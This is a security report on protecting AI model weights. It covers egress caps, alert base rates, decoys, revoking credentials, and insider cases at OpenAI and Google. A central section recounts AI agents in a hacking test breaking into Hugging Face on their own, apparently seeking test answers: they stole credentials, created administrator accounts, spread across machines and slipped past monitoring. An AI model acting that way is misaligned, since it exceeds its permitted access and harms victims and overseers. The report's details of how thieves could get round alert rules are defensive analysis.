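A person who takes an hour to carry a terabyte drive out of the building moves data as fast as a 278-megabyte-per-second link. At 1.15 bits per parameter, the example model takes up 144 gigabytes, which fits on many phones. Greenblatt's list of remaining attacks includes drilling through the walls, having staff smuggle out storage devices, and hiding a small robot in the data centre during construction. He still considered forcing thieves to use such methods a big win, because they have to send somebody or something to the site.

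Developers deliberately send copies of their weights to partners. In February 2026, Anthropic served its main models through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and had versions for national security customers in Amazon's classified clouds. Under a cap of 1 megabyte per second, sending a terabyte model to one partner would take about 12 days. The developer therefore needs a faster approved route, and an intruder who gains control of that route can bypass the cap. Once the copy arrives, its safety depends on the partner's own limits. Anthropic requires partners to have equivalent security, and the examples it lists include audit logs, penetration tests and approval for access, but no limit on outgoing data.

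Limits on outgoing data do little to protect small secrets. A training method that takes 50,000 lines of code fills about 2 megabytes, which could be sent out in 20 seconds even at a limit of 100 kilobytes per second. A thief who already has an encrypted copy of the weights, for example from a backup, only needs to extract the encryption key, which is typically 32 bytes.

Many organisations customise a public model with an adapter, a file of extra weights that may take up only 10 to 200 megabytes. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues estimate that a small team using AI tools sends out about 0.7 gigabytes a day. If outgoing data were capped at that rate, a thief could take the adapter in 20 minutes to 7 hours, depending on its size.

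An intruder can use the model without stealing the weights, by running it on the developer's own machines. Greenblatt thought this less harmful than a stolen copy but still capable of causing huge problems. Distillation doesn't require stealing the weights either. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, as ai.rud.is describes it, counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and the model trained on them improves on tests of high-risk skills. At 20 kilobytes each, 10,000 transcripts total 200 megabytes, which the example service sends out in 50 seconds of normal operation.

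## How is a break-in noticed and contained?

An egress cap gives a security team time to respond to a break-in. To use that time, the team needs records of what happens on its systems, a way to pick out the few that matter, someone to review them at any hour, and permission to cut the intruder off.

### From records to alerts

Different systems record different parts of an intrusion. The login system logs each user and device, and the approval system logs who requested a checkpoint and who approved it. Weight storage logs every read, with the account, the file and the number of bytes. Network equipment keeps flow records, which list the machines that exchanged data, when they did so and how much data moved, but not the contents. Sensors on the servers log the programs that start there, and the cloud provider's management log shows new accounts and changed permissions.

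A SIEM (security information and event management) system gathers these logs, converts them to a common format and searches them together. Suppose that at 02:10 a service account reads 1.5 terabytes from weight storage, and the approval log contains no request for that checkpoint. At 02:20 the machine that received the data starts sending 900 kilobytes per second to an outside address. None of these three records would get much attention alone, because training jobs cause large reads whenever they restart, gaps in an approval log are often clerical errors, and machines send data out all day. A rule that combines the records can alert the staff on call, but only if the records share an identifier, such as a job number, and the machines' clocks agree. If forty jobs share one service account, nobody can tell which job read the data.

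*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) distinguishes two ways to search the records. Signature detection compares activity with descriptions of known attacks. It is fast but tends to miss attacks that nobody has described. Anomaly detection learns what is normal for each user or machine and flags departures from it, so it can catch a new attack or a stolen account. It uses more computing power, and a patient attacker can gradually shift what it treats as normal until it accepts theft, for example by reading a little more each week. Researchers recommended combining the two methods as early as 1988.

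Few activities require access to weights, so defenders can also use simpler rules, such as "No account reads a full checkpoint without an approved job". They can write such a rule without describing an attack or studying anyone's habits. Its usefulness depends on the organisation's discipline, because it will raise alerts constantly if researchers often copy checkpoints informally.

| Signal | Logs that show it | Common innocent cause |
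|---|---|---|
| A large read from the model store, then steady outgoing traffic | Storage, network flow | A delivery to a cloud partner |
| A full checkpoint read with no approved job | Storage, approvals | A new backup service |
| Many small reads that together cover the whole file | Storage | A training restart across many machines |
| A request for a checkpoint's decryption key from a machine that does not normally run the model | Key server | A newly installed server |
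| A job that compresses a model nobody plans to release | Job scheduler | Research on efficiency |
| A very large new file outside the registered weight stores | Storage inventory | A forgotten experiment |
| Outgoing traffic that stays just under the cap at night | Network flow | Customers in another time zone |
| Somebody switches off logging or edits the list of approvers | Management log | Maintenance |

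### Why most alarms are false

Every signal in the table has an innocent cause that happens far more often than theft. The share of alerts that are real is

(p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the proportion of sessions that are malicious, d the chance that a malicious session raises an alert, and f the chance that an innocent one does. Suppose one session in a million is malicious, the detector catches 99 percent of those, and it wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest. Then only 0.099 percent of alerts are real, or about one in 1,000. The detector is very accurate, but there are a million innocent sessions for every malicious one.

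An organisation with 100,000 sessions a day would get about 100 false alarms a day from this detector and one malicious session every ten days. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, two analysts would spend their whole working day dismissing false alarms.

If the SIEM raises an alert only when two independent signals of this quality appear together, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.1 percent of 0.1 percent, or one in a million. It still catches 98 percent of malicious sessions, and about half of its alerts are real. The same organisation gets one false alarm every ten days.

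The two signals are often not independent. A delivery of weights to a cloud partner causes both a large read and heavy outgoing traffic. If a tenth of the sessions that wrongly trigger the first signal also trigger the second, the benefit mostly disappears:

| Detector | Malicious sessions caught | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| One signal | 99% | 0.1% |
| One signal, with a tenth of the false alarms | 99% | 1% |
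| Two independent signals | 98% | 49% |
| Two signals that often share an innocent cause | 98% | 1% |

Planned deliveries can trigger both signals, so the team can register them in advance for the security monitoring system (SIEM) to expect. Requiring both signals also makes the rule easier to evade. A thief who reads the weights on Monday and sends them out from another machine on Thursday will escape a rule that looks only within a single session.

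Axelsson considered the example of a small office network with a million log records and two intrusions a day. Even a detector that caught every intrusion could wrongly flag no more than one event in 100,000 for two thirds of its alerts to be real. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2 percent of its alerts would be real. He doubted that people would tolerate an alarm that was wrong even half the time. Studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that most would already have stopped trusting such an alarm, although nobody had yet run similar experiments in computer security. By that standard, the pair of independent signals is barely good enough.

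A team could also delay its response until more evidence arrives. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" as an alternative to acting on every alert or ignoring them all. For weights, the egress cap determines how long the team can wait. In the earlier example of a trillion-parameter model compressed to 144 gigabytes, a thief limited to 4 megabytes per second gets 5 percent of the file in half an hour.

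### Decoys

A decoy is a file, account or credential that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. The security team can leave a fake cloud credential in the settings of a server that processes outside data, where an intruder is likely to look. The credential gives no access, but any attempt to log in with it raises an alert and identifies the server where it was planted. A decoy checkpoint can be a terabyte of random numbers with a plausible name. Under a strict egress cap, a thief could spend days copying it.

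Decoys are useful even if most intruders miss them, because they cause few false alarms. Suppose one session in a million is malicious, and 30 percent of malicious sessions touch a decoy but only one innocent session in ten million does. Three quarters of the alerts will then be real, a much higher share than two independent signals give. Most false alarms come from backup programs and security scanners that open everything, and the team can exempt those by name.

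Decoys may work particularly well against AI agents. SANS, a security training organisation, recommends using them liberally because agents cannot easily tell real credentials from fake ones. But an employee who knows which checkpoint is fake can avoid it, as can an intruder who already holds the right credential and doesn't need to search.

### The weekend at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's production systems while working as agents in a test of hacking ability, with nobody directing them. Hugging Face believes they were looking for the test's solutions. It did not know whose agents they were when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. A fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, including the agents' preparations elsewhere.

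The agents got in through the servers that process users' uploaded datasets. At 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, according to OpenAI, one of these servers opened a file the agents had built to make it reveal its settings, including credentials. A second flaw later let them run commands there. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by an IT firm, by 19:53 they had created a container with access to the whole machine it ran on, and they then built a self-restarting fleet across eleven machines.

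From then on the agents relied mainly on credentials. They collected the machine's cloud credentials from its metadata service, an internal address that gives programs on a cloud machine temporary login tokens. At 21:23 they joined the company's private network with a key they had found. At 22:43 they obtained the credential of a connector shared by several clusters, which had full administrator rights because of an old configuration error. The trackr.live blog post *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* adds that one of the stored secrets they read held 136 keys, and that the agents had administrator control of two clusters within one second.

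On Sunday they moved through the internal network and reached the source code. OpenAI reports that they downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut their access on Monday 13 July, and their last recorded action was at 14:14 UTC, nearly 58 hours after the first file read.

Hugging Face's defences detected parts of the attack as it happened. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* reports that they blocked numerous attempts of one kind over several days, but that nobody reacted because SIEM systems often log blocked attempts as routine information. noze says the SIEM and the server sensors both produced signals, but that nothing raised their priority. Elastic, which sells a SIEM, has since matched each stage of the attack to detection rules that customers can switch on. Better rules might have helped, but Hugging Face also didn't connect the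 alerts it already had.

The company uses a language model to sort its security alerts and separate real signals from the daily noise. According to its disclosure, AI eventually connected the several signals that together revealed the break-in. This is good evidence that AI triage can find an intruder whom separate alerts have missed, but weaker evidence that it is fast, because the agents had probably held administrator rights for more than a day by then.

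The agents were so noisy that it should have been possible to connect the alerts much earlier. They took about 12,700 actions from Saturday onwards, so even a detector that flagged one action in 1,000 at random would have flagged about 13 of them. Most accounts would produce far fewer alerts in three days. But the agents kept changing credentials and machines, so a SIEM that counted alerts by account would have split those 13 across many accounts. The agents also sent their commands through paste sites and datasets on Hugging Face's own platform, where traffic looks ordinary.

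### The investigation

At one minute per action, a person would need more than seven working weeks to read 17,600 actions. Hugging Face used language models to reconstruct the timeline and list the credentials involved, which took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, which noze identifies as Claude Opus and Fable, but their safeguards blocked the requests, which were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Z.ai, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

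SANS advises organisations to choose and test such a model before they need it. A frontier lab can use its own model, but it should keep a copy that runs separately from the systems under attack. An open-weight model is the obvious choice for other organisations.

The Hugging Face investigation is hard to copy for two reasons. According to passages quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), much of the record came from the agents' own logs, which the team retrieved from an outside machine that the agents had used as a base. Few victims will be able to retrieve such logs. The agents also left encryption keys behind, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*. The keys mattered because an ordinary log search found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and a team that revoked only those would have left the rest working.

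The logs also reduced uncertainty about what data had been taken. Flow records ruled out bulk copying from an internal database, and checks of published software found no tampering. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets connected with hacking tests. It was harder to tell whether the machines were clean, because the agents had scattered test code that looked like real hidden malware. Hugging Face rebuilt the machines it was unsure about, replacing about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies.

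### What separation and faster paging would have changed

Better separation could have kept the damage close to the server that processed the file, though it would not have stopped the first file read. Without access to the metadata service, the agents could not have collected the machine's cloud credentials from it. If each cluster had had its own connector with narrow rights, the credential they stole at 22:43 would have given them access to only one cluster, without administrator rights. Hugging Face has since closed both routes that let datasets run code, blocked containers across the cluster from reaching the metadata service, and tightened the rules on what may start there.

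It also changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder "in minutes, any day of the week". If somebody had been paged about the container at 19:53 on Saturday and had isolated the affected machines within an hour, the agents would probably not have obtained the shared administrator credential. But faster paging depends on correct severity ratings, and in this case the ratings were wrong. Rapid7, another security vendor, suggests watching for data-processing jobs that read credentials or contact internal services they don't need. A dataset server that requests login tokens from the metadata service is unusual enough to justify paging someone at night.

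The delay would have mattered more at a company with secret weights. The agents had 39 and a half hours, from 22:43 on Saturday to 14:14 on Monday. If administrator rights had given them access to the 144-gigabyte model from the earlier example, they could have sent it out at 4 megabytes per second and finished on Sunday morning. At 1 megabyte per second, the theft would have taken 40 hours, and the team would have stopped it less than half an hour before it finished.

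### Who may stop it

An alert can reach the right person and still not lead to containment. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool warned OpenAI that something was scanning its research network. Responders traced the scanning to a hacking test and found that the agents were using an internal service to exchange messages and reach other machines. The on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the test. OpenAI says that leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance at the time, and that some early signs could have led to a faster reaction. Jake Williams, quoted in IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), called the failure to add monitoring after such signs "nothing short of negligence".

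That verdict is easier to reach in hindsight, since a hacking test is supposed to produce alarming activity. But the responders seem to have assumed the scanning was safe because they knew who was doing it. It is easy to make the same mistake with a researcher's account or a familiar backup job.

OpenAI has since reversed the default. When its monitors of models' reasoning and actions page the safety, security and research teams, those teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also building tools to stop a test automatically if nobody answers. A rule like this suits decoys and well-chosen pairs of signals. But if it were applied to a detector with only one real alert in 1,000, it would halt research every day, and staff would soon find a way round it.

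Containment can start with small steps, so that a mistake does little harm. Pausing one job or suspending one account inconveniences one researcher, so the analyst on duty should be able to do it alone. Cutting all outgoing traffic from an inference cluster also cuts off customers, but the organisation still has to name somebody who can order it at any hour without calling the chief executive.

### Rehearsing the response

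The simplest rehearsal is a discussion around a table. Someone reads out the alerts from an invented break-in, one at a time, and the people who would be on call say what they would do, with which account and on whose authority. This takes an afternoon and can expose missing phone numbers and disagreements about who has authority, but the team needs a live drill to find out whether a command fails. In the drill, an authorised tester reads a harmless file that looks like a checkpoint to the monitoring system, sends it to an outside machine that the organisation owns, and uses a decoy credential. The drill should take place on a weekend, and the analysts should not be warned. The team measures the time from the first read to the page, from the page to a person at a keyboard, and from there to the end of the transfer. If the total is longer than a theft would take under the egress cap, the organisation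 has to respond faster or lower the cap.

Speed is becoming more important because criminals have started to use agents too. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (October 2026) gives guidance on machine-speed intrusions by attackers who use automated hacking frameworks.

Responders should practise with clean laptops and a separate chat service. The agents took credentials for Hugging Face's messaging platform, and an intruder with such credentials may be able to read the plan for removing it. Responders should also practise using the model that will analyse the logs, with records from an old incident.

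The hardest part to improvise is revoking credentials. Hugging Face's intruders stole the key that signs login tokens and then made valid tokens for themselves. Against such an intruder, cancelling tokens first achieves almost nothing. A workable order is:

1. Block outgoing traffic from weight storage and the affected machines, and pause their jobs. The team can do this before it knows which credentials the intruder has. It should copy memory, disks and logs before it wipes anything.
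2. Replace whatever can create other credentials: signing keys, administrator accounts in the login system, and the secrets of the build system. Every service must also stop accepting the old signing key.
3. Delete the accounts, programs and network devices that the intruder added. OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created.
4. Revoke the credentials that open weight storage, the key server, the clusters and the cloud accounts.
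5. End all staff sessions and cancel API keys and remote-access keys. A password change alone may leave an existing session open.
6. Give new secrets only to machines that the team has rebuilt or knows to be clean, because an intruder still on a machine can read its replacement credentials too.

The first step should happen immediately, even on incomplete evidence, because nobody can take back stolen weights. The next four are best prepared together and carried out within minutes of each other. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* describes how the agent rebuilt its access each time defenders closed one path. Replacing a signing key can log out the responders and stop the servers that answer customers. The team therefore needs an emergency account that does not depend on that key, and should practise on a test copy of the system first.

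If an intruder has copied an encrypted checkpoint and its decryption key, no later change can stop them from decrypting that copy. Re-encrypting the stored checkpoints under a new key still protects the remaining files, including from an intruder who has the old key but has not yet copied them.

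## What protects against employees and honest mistakes?

An employee can begin a theft by opening a file that the job requires, so fewer alarms apply than for an outside intruder, who has no access at first and must do something unusual to get it. The right controls depend largely on why the employee has become a danger.

### Four kinds of insider

A *malicious* insider decides alone to steal or sabotage, perhaps for money or over a grievance. A *recruited* insider does so for someone who offers money, a job or a cause. A *coerced* insider acts under a threat, such as one against relatives in another country. A *careless* insider means no harm but sends a file to the wrong person or leaves a storage folder open to the public.

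Ahmad Abouammo, who managed media partnerships for Twitter's Middle East region, is a clear case of a foreign government recruiting an employee. He took bribes to pass users' private information to Saudi officials, according to SAN's *Former Twitter worker found guilty of spying for Saudi Arabia*, and a federal jury convicted him on six counts. He was a US citizen, so a company that watched only its foreign staff would have missed him.

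| Insider | What helps most | What helps little |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Narrow access, a second approver, limits on copying | Training in rules the person already knows |
| Recruited | The same, and a duty to report outside offers and jobs | Background checks at hiring, if the recruiter comes later |
| Coerced | Access that nobody can use alone, and a confidential way to ask for help | Threats of punishment |
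| Careless | Safe defaults, automated checks, reporting without blame | Deterrence |

Access limits appear in some form in every row because they work without anyone judging a person's motives. They may help a coerced employee most. Under two-party authorisation, an extortionist who threatens one researcher gains little, because that researcher cannot open the weights alone. The researcher also needs someone to tell about the threat. A company that suspends everyone who reports an approach from a foreign agency will soon stop hearing about them.

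### The recorder in the conference room

Federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, on 9 October 2026. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. The claims by prosecutors and the FBI are allegations that no court has ruled on, and the law presumes him innocent.

According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found the recorder on 30 September behind the television in an executive conference room, hidden in toilet paper and connected to one of the set's USB ports. The company concluded that somebody had installed it about two days earlier and that its contents were encrypted. Executives used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. Security cameras showed Alfozan near the room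 on several dates, although he was not authorised to enter it.

OpenAI told ABC News (*OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug*, 2026) that it had used its own AI models to study the device and identify the employee who had planted it. It then went to the FBI. Prosecutors say Alfozan entered the room on 5 October and appeared to look behind the television. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026), he left a bag in a different room the same day, and security staff found a second, similar recorder in it with his wallet and ID.

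Prosecutors say that before the recorder appeared, the engineer repeatedly used a workplace productivity tool to ask about building addresses and about meeting rooms, their capacities and calendars. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report, cites a court filing on his use of an AI tool meant for OpenAI employees. He allegedly used it to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to learn which company officials would probably meet Saudi ministers. The FBI says he used his wife's AI chatbot for questions about the device (Gioino, 2026, *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*). OpenAI's logs of its internal tools could have recorded his questions to the first two tools, but not those to his wife's chatbot.

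In November, prosecutors alleged that he had also uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). OpenAI had said in October that it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data. Both statements could be true if the files contained other kinds of information, but that information would then have left through Dropbox and photographs as well as the recorder.

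If the filings are right, Alfozan looks most like a recruited insider. Reuters reports that he was often in touch with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted him to join a new AI company in the kingdom. Prosecutors say a Saudi military official booked and paid for the one-way ticket on which Alfozan's wife and son left the country the day after his arrest (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room*). His lawyers reply that he had bought the family's original tickets more than two weeks before the alleged installation, to spend his paternity leave in Saudi Arabia, and that he was weeks from US citizenship. He has since been released on a $1 million bond. On 25 November prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release (KQED, 2026, *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*). His lawyer says he is complying fully with the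 conditions of his release (Focal News, 2026, *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ*).

Stopping a recorder behind a television takes physical controls, because the controls around the weights don't apply to it. According to prosecutors, the door did not enforce the rule about who could use the room. A lock that opens only for those people would have. Staff can also block unused USB ports with a cover. Switching a port off in software may still leave it supplying power, which is all a recorder needs from it. Before sensitive meetings, staff can search the room by hand, which is more reliable than a radio scan because a device that stores sound without transmitting it gives off very little signal. Somebody has to come back for such a device, so a defender who finds one can leave it in place and point a camera at it to get another chance to identify its owner.

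Internal AI tools are a newer problem, because an assistant that can search the whole company may work out in one answer who will travel where, which might take a person days by hand. The assistant should therefore read only what the person asking is allowed to read, and log each question under that person's name. An alert on questions about rooms would be useless, because everyone who books a meeting asks them. A security team could reasonably review more unusual questions, such as a product engineer asking which executives will meet a particular foreign government.

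### Who can read the code

Wide access to information was a long-standing complaint at OpenAI. Five people familiar with its practices told Reuters that the company kept most of its code in a single shared repository (a monorepo). Anyone with access could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. The repository's complexity may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it quickly.

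OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories with strict access controls. It also said that the monorepo holds only some of its code, and neither the weights nor critical details of its models. One of the five people agreed that the company has restricted access to sensitive work. According to another source, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August.

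OpenAI's reply is more reassuring about weights than about training methods. An insider who reads the monorepo cannot run OpenAI's models, but some valuable training ideas take only a few sentences to explain, and the company did not deny that many employees had broad read access. How much this matters depends on what counts as "critical details", which outsiders cannot check. The sources spoke anonymously, and part of their account describes the past.

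A shared repository lets engineers reuse each other's work and lets one person fix a fault everywhere at once. A company can keep most of these benefits by leaving common tools open to everyone and moving the code that sets up training runs into restricted repositories. AI agents need the same limits as the employees who start them. Otherwise, an employee could use an agent to get into repositories that are closed to them.

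### A year of copying at Google

Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, took documents that his job allowed him to read. When the Department of Justice announced charges in 2024, it said he had taken more than 500 confidential files. The files described the chips, networks and software that Google's data centres use to train and run large AI models.

TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* describes how Ding took the material between May 2022 and May 2023. He copied text from Google's source files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded them from Google's network to a personal account. Google's data loss prevention software, which inspects outgoing files for confidential material, raised no alarm. Such software commonly checks for a label attached to a document, the digital fingerprint of a known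 file, or particular passages of text. A PDF made from a note has no label and a new fingerprint, so only a check of the text itself could have recognised the material.

The volume of his transfers would not have exposed him either. He sent 500 files in 346 days, about three every two days, which is fewer than many engineers send in ordinary work. If each file was a megabyte, he could have sent them all in under an hour and a half, even under a strict egress cap of 100 kilobytes per second.

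His motive is hard to categorise. Prosecutors say the copying started in May 2022. In June, CBS News reports, he received emails offering him more than $14,000 a month to be an executive at a Beijing technology company. The following year he founded his own company and pitched it to investors in Beijing. He may have started copying for himself and found a buyer afterwards, or the contact may have begun before the emails.

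According to the indictment, Google was finally alerted by Ding's appearance at the investor conference rather than by its monitoring of files. In December 2023 the company learned that he had presented himself there as the head of a Chinese start-up. It suspended his access, searched the history of his network activity and found the uploads, seven months after the main series had ended. Investigators also found that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while he was in China, so that he seemed to be at work.

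A former Google engineer was first charged with four counts of trade secret theft (Fortune, *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms*, 2024). After an 11-day trial, a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft, covering thousands of pages (Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*).

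### What each control would have caught

| Control | OpenAI case (as alleged) | Ding |
|---|---|---|
| Two-party authorisation for weights | Nothing | Nothing |
| Access to code and documents by project | Perhaps the searches about executives | Only files outside his own work |
| No uploads to personal accounts | The Dropbox files, but not the photographs | The route he used |
| Room locks and searches by hand | The recorder | Nothing |
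| Comparing badge scans with login locations | Nothing | His absence in China |
| Checks on outside jobs and companies | Perhaps the contact about a new venture | His start-up, possibly months earlier |

Blocking personal accounts is the best option because it does not depend on recognising a file. This is harder at Google, where an employee's private and work storage are the same product at the same web address, so the filter has to check which account the person is logged in to. Other companies can block the services they do not use. Neither measure stops someone from photographing a screen with a phone. Some organisations print the reader's name faintly across confidential pages, which won't prevent a photograph but may identify who took it. They can also require the most sensitive documents to be read in a room where phones are not allowed.

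The last two rows depend more on watching people than on watching files, and their false alarms do more damage. Suppose a company with 5,000 staff has five thieves, and a yearly screening for suspicious behaviour catches four of them but wrongly flags 2 percent of everyone else. The screening would flag four thieves and about 100 innocent people. Foreign relatives, one-way tickets and job offers are common in AI research, and in the dispute over Alfozan's travel, the two sides read the same booking very differently. Investigations are therefore safer when they start from what someone did with confidential material, and when a few trained people check the logs discreetly before confronting anybody.

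### Honest mistakes

Anthropic exposed internal material twice in March 2026 without any attacker. The system that holds files for its website left unpublished drafts, including one about a new model called Mythos, where the public could find them. Days later, the company released a version of its programming tool, Claude Code, that included a debugging file anyone could use to recover about half a million lines of source code. Neither leak involved weights, and Anthropic blamed human error for both. It said the second exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials.

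*Safe defaults* would have prevented the first leak. The website system reportedly made each uploaded file public unless somebody changed the setting, so an employee had to remember to make each draft private. With a fail-safe default, files would have stayed private until somebody published them, and forgetting would at worst have left a page missing from the website. Safe defaults matter far more for checkpoints. A storage account that holds them should block all public access, and no individual researcher should be able to override the block.

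Release packages need the same kind of default. Only files on an approved list go in, so a new type of file stays out until somebody approves it.

*Automated checks* catch mistakes that a default cannot rule out. Before each release, a program can open the finished package, compare its contents with the approved list, search for passwords and debugging files, and stop the release if it finds anything unexpected. If a careful engineer forgets a manual step once in 200 releases, a team that releases every day has an 84 percent chance of at least one slip a year (1 − 0.995^365). If a program catches 95 percent of those slips, one will get through about every eleven years on average. Similar programs can search code for credentials before an engineer shares it, and scan the company's storage each night for files that outsiders can open.

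*Blame-free reporting* lets the security team respond to mistakes sooner. An employee who pastes an access key into a public page is often the first to notice. If they report it within ten minutes, the team can cancel the key before many people have seen it. An employee who expects to be fired may quietly delete the page instead, which leaves the key working for anyone who copied it.

After the second leak, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, wrote that a manual step in the release process should have been better automated, and that such a mistake is never one individual's fault. Under this approach, the organisation does not hold a prompt, honest report against the person who made it, and it examines why one mistake was enough to cause a leak. The approach does not excuse theft or hiding an error after discovering it.

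Someone also has to act on the concerns that staff report. According to Reuters' sources, OpenAI employees began raising security concerns with top leaders and the board before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, and some came to think that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security and is strengthening its defences. A simple safeguard is to give each report a named owner and a date for an answer, so that staff can see whether anyone has dealt with it.

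### When an employee tells outsiders

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing information with outside safety organisations. Such cases are difficult because a log of outgoing files looks much the same whether the recipient is a spy or a safety researcher.

There is a good security argument for a strict rule against employees sharing confidential documents on their own authority. Once a document leaves, the company cannot control who reads it next, whatever the employee intended, and a small nonprofit may be much easier to break into than an AI developer. If employees could decide for themselves which outsiders should get confidential material, an insider recruited by an attacker could claim the same freedom, and the security team would have to judge motives it cannot see.

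The counterargument is that a developer controls nearly all the evidence about its own safety and has an interest in withholding what is embarrassing. Internal complaints may not be enough. The public knows about the old concerns over OpenAI's repository because people described them to Reuters, after colleagues had already raised them with the company's leaders and board. If a company dismisses employees for any unapproved contact, they may also keep quiet about faults that endanger people outside the company.

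The two arguments conflict less often if the rules separate kinds of information. An outsider can usually judge a warning such as "the company skipped a test it had promised" without seeing weights, credentials, unpatched flaws or training methods. A developer can prohibit sharing those four under any circumstances, and state in advance which safety results and concerns staff may share outside the company, and with whom. Somebody who does not manage the team concerned should decide unclear cases quickly, with a right of appeal to the board. The rules must also apply equally to all recipients, because a company that tolerates gossip with friends at rival labs but dismisses people who talk to its critics will find it hard to argue that the rules exist for security.

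Employees will also have less reason to pass material on privately if outside organisations can test the models themselves, under contract and with credentials that the developer can revoke.

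## How do small research organisations protect the model access they are lent?

Outside evaluators borrow access to a model to find out whether it is dangerous. Most of these evaluators are small organisations, and thieves would want the same access. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do by themselves, is a well-documented case because it has described its defences and two attacks on them in 2026.

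### Why a small evaluator is a target

Evaluators often test versions of models that customers never see. SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone misuse biology, asks developers for versions without safety filters or safety fine-tuning, to measure what a model could do if somebody got past its safeguards. Evaluators also ask for the raw chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, which developers often hide from customers. A criminal with a key to an unprotected version could get help with an attack, and a rival company could train its own model on the hidden reasoning.

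One evaluator may hold keys from several developers at once. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each lent METR their most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and told it how they use and monitor AI internally. An intruder who could not break into any of the four might try METR instead, where far fewer people defend the systems. After the 2026 attacks, METR hired a security lead and planned to add one full-time security engineer.

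Once someone copies a transcript, nobody can recall it, even if the developer cancels the evaluator's keys. The transcript may contain hidden reasoning, a working method for getting past a safeguard, or the first evidence of what an unreleased model can do.

### Four categories and six levels

METR (2026) sorts its data and keys into four categories, from least to most sensitive:

| Category | Information | Keys |
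|---|---|---|
| Published | Released transcripts and results | None |
| Generic model access | Unpublished results and outputs from public models | Keys to public models |
| Sensitive model access | Results and outputs from private models, or with hidden reasoning | Keys to hidden reasoning, unreleased models, or models without their normal safeguards |
| Highly sensitive | Model architectures, training processes, release dates, internal incidents | None |

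METR puts strict barriers around the last two categories and tries to keep work in the first two easy. This suits a research organisation, because staff who have to follow the strictest rules for every experiment will look for ways round them. But METR's security then depends on putting each item in the right category.

METR uses a separate scale of six confidentiality levels to decide who may see which information, including information about funding and policy work. The levels run from public information to information that only one project team may see. METR puts the level at the front of Slack channel names and document titles so that nobody has to remember it, and its software stops staff from sharing a document outside the organisation unless they have marked it for sharing.

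Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is, and call the developer "playful-panda lab". The habit should keep them from using the real names in a café or on a call that others can overhear. Codenames also reduce what an intruder can learn from staff messages. They don't help when a model mentions its own name in a transcript, so only the researchers on an evaluation can generate or read that model's outputs. Those researchers also work in a secret copy of METR's evaluation code, made for that evaluation.

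New staff at METR practise answering awkward questions in one-to-one training. METR also warns them about less obvious leaks, such as a calendar entry shown on the display outside a meeting room, or a bet on a public prediction market about something they know from work. Even saying truthfully that METR has no access to a model is a leak, because refusing to comment on the next model would then suggest that METR has access to it. Staff log and review their slips and near misses.

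### The route to a lent model

In February 2026, METR described technical controls that resemble a small version of the developers' own. Its central login system accepts only FIDO2, the standard that hardware security keys use, and most services also require a METR-approved device. An allowlist limits which programs can run on staff computers. Staff must use a separate browser profile for work, with its own list of permitted extensions.

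At METR, a researcher who wants to query a lent model must log in to a virtual private network to reach the internal systems. The connection to the model is inside a private part of the cloud that outsiders cannot reach. An internal gateway checks a token with every request, so network access alone is not enough. Inside the evaluation platform, she can see transcripts only from models she is authorised to use.

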